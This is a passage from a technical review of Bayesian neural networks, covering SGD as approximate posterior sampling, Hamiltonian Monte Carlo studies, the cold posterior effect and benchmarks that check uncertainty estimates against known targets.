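An older claim about SGD concerns the path of a single run. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, analysed training with a constant learning rate η. As in SWAG, noise in the batch gradients keeps the weights moving around an optimum. Let m be the batch size, A the Hessian of the average loss and C the covariance of the gradient from one example. If the gradient noise is Gaussian with constant covariance, the steps are small and the loss is quadratic near the optimum, the weights settle into a Gaussian distribution whose covariance Σ satisfies

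AΣ + ΣA = (η/m) C

With n training examples, the posterior near the same optimum has covariance A⁻¹/n. For a single weight, the SGD variance is ηC/(2mA), which equals the posterior variance when η = 2m/(nC). In this setting, SGD samples from the posterior if the user sets the learning rate for that purpose.

With many weights, a single learning rate usually can't make SGD's spread match the posterior in every direction. If the model is well specified, C approximately equals A under log loss, and the equation gives Σ = (η/2m)I. SGD then spreads equally in every direction, while the posterior is wider where the loss is flatter. For example, with 10,000 examples and two directions with curvatures of 100 and 1, the posterior standard deviations are 0.001 and 0.01. The learning rate that brings SGD closest to the posterior in KL divergence gives a standard deviation of 0.0014 in both directions,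 which is about seven times too small in the flatter one. Multiplying each step by the inverse of C and setting η = 2m/n removes the mismatch, if the assumptions hold.

Mandt and colleagues assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction, but large networks have many directions in which it is flat. Their result also describes only the area around one optimum, so it is closer to the reasoning behind SWAG than to evidence that separate runs sample the whole posterior. Most of the runs in the function-counting experiments stopped as soon as they fitted the training labels, probably before the distribution that Mandt and colleagues describe could form.

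### Later tests of the volume hypothesis

Researchers now often call this idea the volume hypothesis, which says that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy much more space than those that do not. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes an early test called "Guess & Check", which draws random weights until the training loss falls below a threshold. On very simple tasks, this generalised about as well as gradient descent. However, similar accuracy is weaker evidence that training samples from the posterior than finding the same functions at the same frequencies would be.

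Other comparisons found a clear role for SGD. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), widening the layers improved networks trained by SGD but had little effect on randomly sampled ones. The paper attributes the improvement to SGD's bias towards larger margins, meaning that the network separates the classes more decisively. Extra depth harmed both kinds of network, which suggests that this effect comes from the architecture.

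*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a model represents an unknown matrix as a product of several others. It proves that the volume hypothesis fails when the width is large compared with the depth, and holds in the opposite case. The proof does not carry over directly to image classifiers. In the MNIST experiment, posterior draws for a wide, shallow network were slightly more accurate than networks trained with SGD.

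Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that conflicting results may come from different amounts of training data. They estimated how many weight settings of a binary network reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Across several architectures and datasets, the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This is consistent with the MNIST experiments, where SGD variants followed the posterior more closely with more examples.

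Mingard's later thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that stochastic optimisers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, and examines how this breaks down and leads to feature learning. One part is headed "Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Depends on the neural network".

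## Experiments: long-run sampling of the posterior on real data

Mingard and colleagues used the posterior of an infinitely wide network as their reference. For a network of ordinary width, the best available approximation to the exact posterior comes from running a sampler, usually Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), over the weights for a very long time. Researchers use such runs to measure how well methods that need less computation approximate the posterior. In some cases, the posterior has predicted worse than the methods they were checking against it.

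### How HMC draws a sample

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle moving over a landscape. The height of the landscape is the negative log posterior, up to a constant:

U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

Each new sample takes three steps:

1. Give the particle a random momentum m, drawn from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate its motion in many small steps of size Δ. Each one changes m by −(Δ/2)∇U(w), then w by Δm, then m by −(Δ/2)∇U(w) again, with the gradient taken at the new position.
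3. Compare the total energy H = U(w) + ½‖m‖² before and after. Move to the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_before − H_after)), and otherwise record the old weights again.

The momentum carries the particle uphill as well as down, so the particle does not settle at the most probable weights as an optimiser would. Exact motion would keep H constant. Moving in finite steps introduces an error in H, which the sampler's third step corrects for. If the error raises H by 0.33, the sampler accepts the move with probability 0.72. The user discards the first samples, called the burn-in, because they still depend on the starting point.

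To choose how long the particle should travel between samples, suppose the posterior of a weight were a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation α. The particle would oscillate around zero, and after a quarter of a period, a time of πα/2, its position would be α times its initial momentum. Since that momentum was freshly drawn at random, the new sample would be independent of the old one.

In the long run, HMC visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, as long as the particle can reach every region. Because it does not assume that the posterior is Gaussian, researchers use it as the standard for judging methods that need less computation. But every small step needs the gradient over the whole training set. Stochastic-gradient samplers reduce this computation by using small batches and skipping the accept-or-reject step, which biases their samples. The simplest of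 them, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), adds Gaussian noise to ordinary gradient steps.

### The 2021 study

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on networks previously considered too large for it. For images, they used a ResNet-20, a residual network with 20 layers and about 270,000 weights, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, they used a network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers. They replaced batch normalisation in the ResNet because it makes the output for one training example depend on the others, and they trained the ResNet on 40,960 of the 50,000 images.

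| Data | Chains | Samples kept | Small steps per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 720 | 70,248 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 120 | 70,248 |
| IMDB | 3 | 1,200 | 24,836 |

Each chain started from different random weights and discarded its first 50 samples as burn-in. One CIFAR-10 sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's tensor processing units. The whole CIFAR-10 run needed as much computation as 60 million epochs of training, compared with 25,000 epochs for an ensemble of 50 networks.

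HMC had the highest accuracy and the lowest log loss on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it classified 89.6% of test images correctly, compared with 88.5% for the ensemble and 83.4% for a single network trained by SGD. The single network was clearly overconfident. On CIFAR-10 the other methods were slightly underconfident, and the ensemble and a variational Gaussian had the best calibration. On five small regression datasets, using a network with a single hidden layer of 50 units, HMC generally matched or beat the alternatives.

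The single network was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly flipped and cropped versions of each image. Izmailov and colleagues left augmentation out because the resulting loss is not a proper likelihood. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) used augmentation and all 50,000 images to train a similar ResNet-20 by SGD to 92.2% accuracy, which is better than the HMC result. The comparison by Izmailov and colleagues therefore shows that averaging over the posterior improves on a single network trained on the same unaugmented data, but not that HMC beats the best ordinary training.

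### Agreement with HMC and closeness to the target

Izmailov et al. measured how closely each method that needs less compute reproduced the HMC predictions. Agreement is the share of test images on which the method and HMC predict the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. For example, predictions of 0.9 and 0.7 for one of two classes have a total variation of 0.2. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two combined. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and other damage.

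| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Single network, SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Variational Gaussian | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
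| SGLD with momentum | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| The same, cyclical step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| The same, preconditioned | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 | 73.4% | 79.7% |

The ensemble follows the posterior much better than the variational Gaussian and about as well as SGLD, which supports the view that deep ensembles are approximately Bayesian. Izmailov and colleagues claim that the ensemble beats SGLD on total variation for ordinary test images, but they report 0.115 for the ensemble and 0.110 for SGLD, so SGLD does slightly better.

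On corrupted images, HMC was the least accurate method. SGLD was the most accurate, although its agreement with HMC was the third lowest. Izmailov et al. found the same weakness in a small network trained on MNIST digits and tested on noisy ones.

Agreement with HMC shows that a method computes nearly what Bayes' rule implies for the chosen architecture, prior and noise model, but not that its predictions are close to the target. Suppose the true probability of a class is 0.9, the exact posterior predictive probability is 0.6 and an approximation gives 0.8. The approximation is far from the exact posterior predictive, yet its regret is 0.04 nats, compared with 0.23 for the exact one. Assessing closeness to the target requires observed outcomes, for example to compare the log loss of both methods on the same test set.

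The calibration results support the same conclusion. The variational Gaussian was further from HMC than any other method except the single network, but it was better calibrated than the samplers that approximated HMC closely.

### Did the chains converge?

Nobody can prove that a sampler has found every important region of the posterior. The usual check is to start several chains from different points and see whether they give the same answer. The statistic R̂ compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. For M chains with many samples each, the version in the 2021 study is approximately

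R̂ ≈ 1 + ((M + 1)/M) × (variance of the chain means) / (average variance within a chain)

R-hat is close to 1 when the chains agree. Izmailov et al. found values below 1.1 for 91% of predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. R-hat was very large for some individual weights, so the chains clearly sampled different regions of weight space. Since only predictions matter, Izmailov et al. concluded that a single chain captures most of the posterior's variety.

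A threshold of 1.1 is fairly permissive. With three chains, it allows the standard deviation of the chain means to be 27% of the standard deviation within a chain. On some CIFAR-10 images, successive HMC samples gave the true class a probability near 1, then near 0, then near 1 again. If the standard deviation within a chain is 0.4 for such an image, the chain means can have a standard deviation of 0.11 and still pass, which is enough to change the predicted class when two classes are close.

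Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, tested the same samples on both ordinary and corrupted images. All three chains predicted the same class on 90% of ordinary test images, but on fewer than 60% of images with some kinds of corruption. To see how much of this was chance, they built artificial chains by redrawing samples from the first chain with replacement. These agreed on more than 94% of images under every corruption. The real chains also differed in accuracy by up to eight percentage points on some corruptions, and the second was less accurate than the other two on all of them. Redrawing treats successive samples as independent, so it probably understates chance variation somewhat, but a gap this large suggests each chain explored a different part of the posterior.

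This limits what we can conclude from the HMC predictions. On ordinary images, the best of the samplers that need less compute agreed with HMC on 92.7% of cases, and the HMC chains agreed with each other on 94.0%, so some of the sampler's disagreement with HMC may be HMC's own error. The single SGD network agreed with HMC on only 85.5%, which is low enough to count as a poor approximation. HMC is a weaker reference on corrupted images, where a method that disagrees with the three incomplete chains might still be closer to the full posterior.

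HMC's poor accuracy on corrupted images is harder to attribute to incomplete mixing. Averaged over all corruptions, the chains' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, while HMC was six points less accurate than the ensemble. Sharma et al. also ran HMC on small regression networks, where sampling is much easier, and tested them on inputs from a gap in the training data. As they sampled more of the weights, the predictions improved at first and then got worse.

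### The cold posterior effect

A year before the HMC study, Wenzel and colleagues had reported that networks predict better if one deliberately distorts the posterior. They sampled from

p_T(w | D) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T)

where T is called the temperature. The ordinary posterior has T = 1. At T = 1/10 the formula counts every training example ten times and raises the prior to the tenth power. As T approaches zero, only the most probable weights remain. A posterior with T below 1 is called cold.

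At T = 1, a ResNet-20 sampled this way on CIFAR-10 did worse than one network trained by SGD. Temperatures below 1/10 improved both accuracy and log loss, and the sampled ResNet-20 still beat the single network at T = 0.0001. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake.

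If the prior and noise model are right, Bayes' rule gives the best predictions on average, so no temperature should reliably beat T = 1. Temperature also affects the error bars. Around a single Gaussian peak, lowering it from 1 to T multiplies the variance of the weights by T, so a temperature of 0.01 makes their standard deviations ten times smaller. Better predictions at that temperature do not show that such narrow error bars are correct.

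Wenzel et al. first checked their sampler for faults. They compared it with HMC on networks of one to three layers with ten units each, using data generated from the prior, and both methods predicted best at T = 1. On the real data, cold posteriors still predicted better than T = 1 at every batch size they tried. They concluded that inference was accurate enough and suspected that the prior was causing the effect.

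### Testing the proposed causes

Data augmentation became the leading suspected reason that cooling the posterior helps. Each image appears in many versions during training, but the usual loss counts it as one observation. According to *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024), this undercounts the data, so the posterior underfits, and cooling compensates. If augmentation made each image as informative as five independent ones, T = 1/5 would be about right for the likelihood. The true factor is unknown because versions of one image are not independent.

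Izmailov and colleagues tested this by rerunning the code of Wenzel et al. with and without augmentation:

| Normalisation and data | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, augmented | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Batch normalisation, not augmented | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response normalisation, augmented | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
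| Filter response normalisation, not augmented | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helps only with augmentation. But augmentation at T = 0.1 still gives the best predictions, so dropping augmentation removes the anomaly but lowers accuracy.

Wenzel et al. used no augmentation on the film reviews, so these seemed to be a counterexample. But Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, where the original paper had reported 81%. Their own HMC runs also predicted best at T = 1. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) concludes that the effect nearly vanishes without augmentation in every example from the 2020 paper. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that cooling the likelihood alone is enough to correct for augmentation.

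Undercounting may not fully explain the cold posterior effect. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built augmentation into the model so that the likelihood was valid, and cold posteriors still did better.

In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, Aitchison (2020) gives a second explanation, which is that the labels in datasets such as CIFAR-10 contain little noise because the datasets' creators left out ambiguous images. Suppose three people label an image independently, each choosing "cat" with probability 0.8 and "dog" with probability 0.2, and the image enters the dataset only if all three agree. They all choose "cat" with probability 0.512 and "dog" with probability 0.008, so 98% of such images in the dataset are labelled "cat". A noise model for a single labeller would greatly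 overestimate the noise in these labels. With S labellers, the probability that all of them choose a given label is the single-labeller probability to the power S, which has the same form as a likelihood cooled to T = 1/S.

In Gaussian process regression, where there is no sampling error, assuming too large a noise variance is enough to make cooling improve the posterior. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) notes that, for a squared-error likelihood, cooling the likelihood to temperature T gives the exact posterior of the same model with noise variance Tσ² instead of σ². So if the analyst assumes four times the true noise variance, T = 1/4 restores the correct posterior.

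Aitchison compared two subsets of a collection of galaxy images, each labelled by about 50 volunteers. One subset was chosen at random, and the other contained the images on which the volunteers agreed most. Cooling changed test error and log loss by a factor of about three on the high-agreement subset, but by only about 20% on the random one. On CIFAR-10 images with around 50 human labels each, cooling had a strong effect when the network trained on one label per image and almost none when it trained on all of them.

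Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, found evidence against curation as the main cause. CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, are both curated, but neither showed the effect without data augmentation. When they simulated curation with trained networks as labellers, the effect appeared only if they also curated the test set.

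Noci and colleagues also tested the third suspected cause of the cold posterior effect, the prior. The likelihood grows with the number of training examples while the prior stays the same, so a bad prior should do the most harm when data are scarce. If curation were the cause, the best temperature should not depend on the size of a random subset. They trained on subsets of SVHN with 4,096 to 32,768 images, without augmentation, and the effect grew stronger as the subsets shrank. They saw the same trend with two Gaussian clusters of points that a straight line separates optimally, where the ordinary posterior gave a more complicated boundary than the cold one.

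Wenzel et al. had also reported that networks drawn from their prior assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, and that changing the prior variance did not remove the cold posterior effect. Yet Izmailov et al. found that, with 40,960 images and no augmentation, HMC predicted better than the single SGD network at every prior variance they tried. On film reviews, three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. These results are compatible if the standard prior is poor but does limited damage when data are plentiful.

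### Where the matter stands in 2026

No single cause accounts for all the results. Noci et al. could produce the cold posterior effect with any one of curation, augmentation or small samples, and they expect no simple fix. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* reports that a better model of label noise reduces the effect without eliminating it. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues more generally that the effect implies that the model is misspecified and that its posterior underfits. On this view, cooling can amount to choosing a better likelihood and prior. Statisticians have also studied misspecified models that overfit and benefit from temperatures above 1.

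The effect also appears outside image classification. In *Priors Matter* (2025), agents that used Bayesian neural networks to learn simple video games by trial and error scored higher at lower temperatures. Such agents start with little data, and the subset experiments suggest that a bad prior hurts when data is scarce.

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) examines Gaussian approximations with a separate variance for each weight, which are too narrow in weight space but can be too wide in their predictions. In the earlier example of two weights with unit variances and a correlation of 0.9, the closest uncorrelated Gaussian has variances of 0.19. The output w₁ − w₂ has a true variance of 0.2, but the approximation gives 0.38. Cooling to T = 0.53 corrects this. The approximation also gives 0.38 for the output w₁ + w₂, whose true variance is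 3.8, so cooling makes that error worse, and no single temperature can correct the error bars at every input.

For a simplified two-layer linear network, *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* proves that this kind of variational approximation returns to the prior as the network gets wider, whatever the data. In this setting, a benefit from changing the temperature would come from the approximation rather than the posterior. HMC helps separate the two, because if cooling improves a variational method but not a well-mixed HMC run, poor inference is the likely cause.

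### Cheaper samplers

Few groups have the compute to run 60 million epochs, so much recent work tries to sample the posterior with less. Microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo moves the particle over a surface of constant energy and explores difficult posteriors much faster than methods based on HMC. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) combines it with an ensemble and optimisation techniques, which makes the running time more predictable and the work easier to run in parallel. The paper reports that the previous best samplers took considerably longer than non-Bayesian training, even for small networks.

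The microcanonical method also needed gradients over the full dataset, which ruled out large-scale problems. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) develops a version that works with small batches. Small batches bring back the gradient noise that biases SGLD, so it is still useful to compare the results with full-data sampling on smaller networks. Speed alone also does not solve the problem that Sharma and colleagues found. A faster sampler still needs several independent chains, which should agree on shifted inputs as well as ordinary ones.

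*Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) uses sequential Monte Carlo, which starts with a population of weight settings and raises the likelihood to a power β. Normally β increases from 0 to 1, so that the population moves from the prior to the posterior. In the paper's experiments, adapting β this way left an effective sample size of one. A single network then had all the importance weight, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty would have been zero everywhere. The paper instead holds β fixed at a value that flattens the likelihood, which spreads the importance weight over more networks. It calls the result a cold posterior, although a flattened likelihood is warm in the convention of Wenzel et al. Agreement with this sampler would show that a method approximates the flattened distribution, not the posterior at T = 1.

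## Simulations: uncertainty estimates checked against a known target

A long HMC run approximates the posterior for a given network and prior, but nobody knows the target function behind CIFAR-10 or a set of film reviews, so the posterior can't be checked against it. In a simulation, researchers generate the target themselves. They draw a function at random, add noise to its values to make training data, and keep the function hidden from the method under test. They can then compute the method's true error at any input and compare it with the method's uncertainty estimate.

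### Posterior risk

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods in this way. The tests needed a standard for a correct uncertainty estimate, and the actual squared error at an input is a poor one because a prediction can be right by luck. Suppose a network predicts 3 at an input far from its training data, and the target there happens to be 3. The error is zero, but the data could not have shown this, so a sound uncertainty estimate would still be large.

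Wizgall and colleagues therefore average over all the targets that are plausible given the data. Because they chose the prior and the noise, they can compute the reference posterior, the posterior under the process that generated the data. Their measure, posterior risk, is the expected loss of the network's prediction when the target is drawn from the reference posterior.

Under squared loss, this has a simple form. Write a for the prediction at an input x, m and v for the mean and variance of f(x) under the reference posterior, and σ² for the noise variance. If the target is f, the expected loss is σ² + (f(x) − a)². Averaging the second term over the reference posterior gives

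E[(f(x) − a)²] = E[(f(x) − m)²] + 2(m − a) E[f(x) − m] + (m − a)²

The middle term is zero because m is the mean of f(x), so

posterior risk = σ² + v + (a − m)²

The noise variance σ² is the aleatoric part. The rest, v + (a − m)², is the epistemic part, or the expected regret of this particular prediction. The variance v comes from the shortage of data and is the same for every method. Wizgall and colleagues call (a − m)² the deployment gap. It comes from flaws in the method, such as a poor prior, an unsuitable architecture or a bad training run. If m = 2, v = 1 and the network predicts a = 3, the expected regret is 2, and half of it is the deployment gap. A method with the right prior and exact inference would have no gap, and its own posterior variance would equal v.

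### Real inputs with artificial targets

The benchmark takes its inputs from 13 public datasets, on subjects such as diamonds, concrete and white wine, with 4 to 21 columns each. Wizgall and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with ones generated from three kinds of prior: Gaussian processes, sums of 200 random decision trees (which produce functions with sudden jumps), and random neural networks with one hidden layer of 50 units.

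They combined these with four patterns of noise: constant, rising steadily in one direction, high in two separate regions, or jumping at a boundary. The training inputs either covered the whole range of the data or excluded the fifth of the data furthest from the centre, so that the methods had to extrapolate there. They repeated each of the resulting 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks with ten random seeds.

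Each method received between 336 and 4,771 training examples, depending on the dataset. Wizgall and colleagues tuned its settings by checking its total predictive variance against held-out outcomes, which practitioners can also do with real data. They computed the rank correlation between its epistemic estimates and the true expected regret across the test inputs. The correlation is 1 if the method orders the inputs perfectly from most to least certain, and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. It does not depend on scale, so a method whose error bars were all ten times too narrow could still score 1.

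### Which methods came closest

The average correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Two methods had the highest correlations for both: a variational Gaussian process that models the noise level with a second Gaussian process, and a version of SNGP with an added output for the noise. DEUP and an evidential network had the lowest epistemic correlations. An evidential network is a single network trained to output a distribution over possible predictions, without a posterior over its weights.

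Methods did better when the target came from a prior like their own. Tree-based methods had an average rank of 9.0 when the target was a sum of trees and 12.8 otherwise. But the same methods ranked best and worst under all three priors, so the success of the Gaussian process methods does not depend on their prior matching the one the target came from.

Two features of the benchmark probably help the leading methods, however. Distance between inputs is a fairly good guide to uncertainty when the data has only a few numerical columns, but less so for images. The deep ensembles also had only ten members, and a variance estimated from ten numbers is imprecise. Wizgall and colleagues calculate that this imprecision alone limits the rank correlation to about 0.7. For methods that needed only one training run, such as dropout and SWAG, they drew 128 samples, which raises the limit to about 0.97.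 The leading methods compute their variance from a formula and have no such limit. The results are therefore a fair guide to ensembles of the usual size, but not to much larger ones.

For every method, the epistemic estimates followed the reference variance v more closely than the expected regret v + (a − m)², as the earlier theory would suggest, since posterior spread leaves out bias. The estimates followed the actual squared error only weakly, but this is a less serious shortcoming. Even with exact inference, the squared error at one input is v times the square of a standard Gaussian draw, so it varies too much from input to input for any estimate to rank it well.

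DEUP's poor result is more surprising because DEUP was designed to include the deployment gap. It trains a second network on held-out data to predict the first network's squared error, then subtracts an estimate of the noise. This is difficult partly because squared errors are very noisy. With a noise variance of 0.3 and an expected regret of 0.05, a single squared error has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Estimating the regret to within 0.025 would take roughly 400 outcomes at similar inputs. The benchmark's version of DEUP also subtracts the same noise level everywhere, so when the noise varies across inputs, it counts some of that variation as epistemic. Looking at errors is the right way to find the gap, but these results suggest that it takes a lot of data or repeated outcomes at the same input.

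### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether methods confuse noise with ignorance. Some correlation between the two is correct, because noisy outcomes reveal less about the target and leave the posterior wider. Across the benchmark, the true noise variance had a rank correlation of 0.42 with v. Its correlation with the expected regret was lower and depended on the method, since each method has its own deployment gap:

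| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | True correlation of noise and expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| SWAG | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The evidential trees ranked the inputs identically on both measures, so their epistemic estimate added nothing to the ranking. For the ensemble and the Laplace approximation, the correlation was slightly below 0.42, which is reasonable for methods that try to estimate v. But a low correlation does not make the estimates accurate. The methods that best separated the two kinds of uncertainty did not have the most accurate epistemic estimates. Success at detecting unfamiliar inputs was not a reliable guide to accuracy either, as the paper's experiment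 with red and white wines shows.

### The effect of spectral normalisation

SNGP uses spectral normalisation, a distance-preserving cap on its weight matrices. It reached a correlation of 0.65 with expected regret, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features but has no cap. The two methods also differ in their last layer, so this comparison does not show that the cap caused SNGP's higher correlation.

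Wizgall and colleagues therefore retuned eight neural-network methods with the cap. As a control, they also retuned the methods with strong weight decay, which keeps weights small too but does not specifically preserve distances. Four of the eight methods, including the last-layer Laplace approximation, derive their epistemic estimate from the features of a single network. For these four, the cap raised the estimate's correlation with expected regret by 0.10 to 0.11 and its correlation with v by up to 0.26. The gain from weight decay was at most half as large. For the Laplace methods, the cap helped more in deeper networks, which preserved distances worst without it.

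The cap did not change the epistemic estimates of ensembles and dropout, which do not rely on one network's features to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Retraining on fresh data

Jiménez and colleagues used a different reference. Instead of asking which targets one dataset leaves plausible, they fixed a single target and measured how much a trained network changes when the training data change. They generated 20 datasets from the rapidly oscillating curve described earlier and trained ten networks on each, with different random starts. The variance of the 200 predictions at an input splits into two parts:

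total variance = average variance within a dataset + variance of the dataset averages

The variance within a dataset comes from the random starts, and the variance of the averages comes from the choice of data. All members of a standard deep ensemble train on the same data, so their disagreement can measure only the first part directly. Neither part includes bias, the distance between the average prediction and the target. In the simulation, the bias is computable because the target is known:

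| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 examples | Bias, 100 examples | Epistemic variance, 500 examples | Bias, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on fresh data | 0.041 | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.003 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.190 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| Variational Gaussian | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
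| Laplace | 4.211 | 0.133 | 0.487 | 0.115 |
| HMC | 2.131 | 0.179 | 0.378 | 0.129 |

With 100 examples, the ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the variance found by retraining. Its bias of 0.147 contributes at least 0.147² = 0.022 to the average squared error, three times the ensemble's variance. A bootstrap ensemble should capture some of the variation between datasets, because it trains each member on a different random part of the data, but it did no better.

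The noise estimate absorbs this bias. If the network learns its noise level by maximum likelihood, the estimate at x tends towards

(f(x) − f̂(x))² + σ²(x)

where f̂ is the network's predicted mean.

Jiménez and colleagues conclude that existing methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty, and recommend treating the estimates as lower bounds. Their results do not fully support this. Laplace and HMC gave variances far above the retraining variance, and also above the squared bias. With 100 examples, HMC's estimate of the noise level was also off by 7.9 on average, although the true standard deviation of the noise never exceeds 1. The HMC run used only 200 samples with a very small step size and had probably not converged, so it is weak evidence about the exact posterior. It does show that a practical approximation can overestimate uncertainty as well as underestimate it.

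A repeat of the exercise used 1.2 million New York taxi trips, divided into 100 separate training sets. The average variance across retrained networks was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from random starts. A deep ensemble can measure only the variance from random starts, and its estimate of 0.0083 was fairly close. The HMC estimate was 0.1148, about nine times the total variance.

The retraining variance and the reference posterior can disagree even in principle. A model that always predicts zero has no retraining variance, because new data never change its output, but its expected regret under the reference posterior is v + m², which can be very large. Retraining variance measures how stable a training procedure is, so it needs a separate check for bias. Expected regret under the reference posterior includes both the shortage of data and the method's own error, but computing it requires knowing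 the prior that generated the target.

### What a coin shows about joint predictions

Most tests of a classifier score one label at a time, and such scores cannot measure epistemic uncertainty. For example, suppose Ann knows that a coin is fair, while Ben knows nothing about it and considers every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. Both give the next toss a one-half probability of heads, so they will receive the same score whatever happens, although Ann has no epistemic uncertainty and Ben has a great deal.

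They differ when they predict two tosses together. Ann gives two heads a probability of 1/4. Ben has to average p² over all values of p, which gives 1/3. In general,

E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)

so the joint probability of two heads exceeds the product of the separate probabilities by exactly the variance of p. For Ben this is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. This variance is the epistemic uncertainty under squared error, so joint predictions contain the information that separate predictions leave out.

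The difference grows with more tosses. Ann gives ten heads in a row a probability of about 0.001, and Ben gives it 1/11. If Ben's prior is right and the coin could have any bias, Ann's log loss on ten tosses is 6.93 nats and Ben's is 5.85 on average. Ben's joint log loss is the sum of his losses on each toss, as in the running forecast behind the marginal likelihood. His loss is lower because he updates his forecast after each toss, while Ann is already certain of the coin's bias and never changes hers.

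The same reasoning explains why evidential networks did badly. For numerical outcomes, these networks output a parameter ν that divides the total variance into an aleatoric share ν/(1 + ν) and an epistemic share 1/(1 + ν). Raising ν from 1 to 9 changes the shares from 50% each to 90% aleatoric and 10% epistemic, but the other parameters can adjust so that the predicted distribution of a single outcome stays exactly the same. Training on outcomes one at a time therefore cannot determine the split, as Mira Jürgens and co-authors showed in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024). In practice, the split is determined by an extra penalty in the loss, which lowers ν where errors are large, so noisy regions also receive high epistemic estimates.

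### The Neural Testbed

Ian Osband and co-authors built a benchmark around joint predictions in *The Neural Testbed* (2021). A random neural network generates each classification problem, and the method under test learns from a sample of labelled inputs. It then predicts new labels, either one at a time or ten together. For a method with a posterior over weights, the joint probability of ten labels is

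p(y₁, …, y₁₀) = E_w[p(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × p(y₁₀ | x₁₀, w)]

The product goes inside the average because multiplying ten separately averaged predictions would treat the labels as independent and discard the information each label gives about the function.

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) reports that, after tuning, most methods were statistically indistinguishable from an ordinary well-tuned network at predicting single labels. The methods differed significantly when predicting ten labels together, and *The Neural Testbed* found that several of the most popular Bayesian methods did poorly at this.

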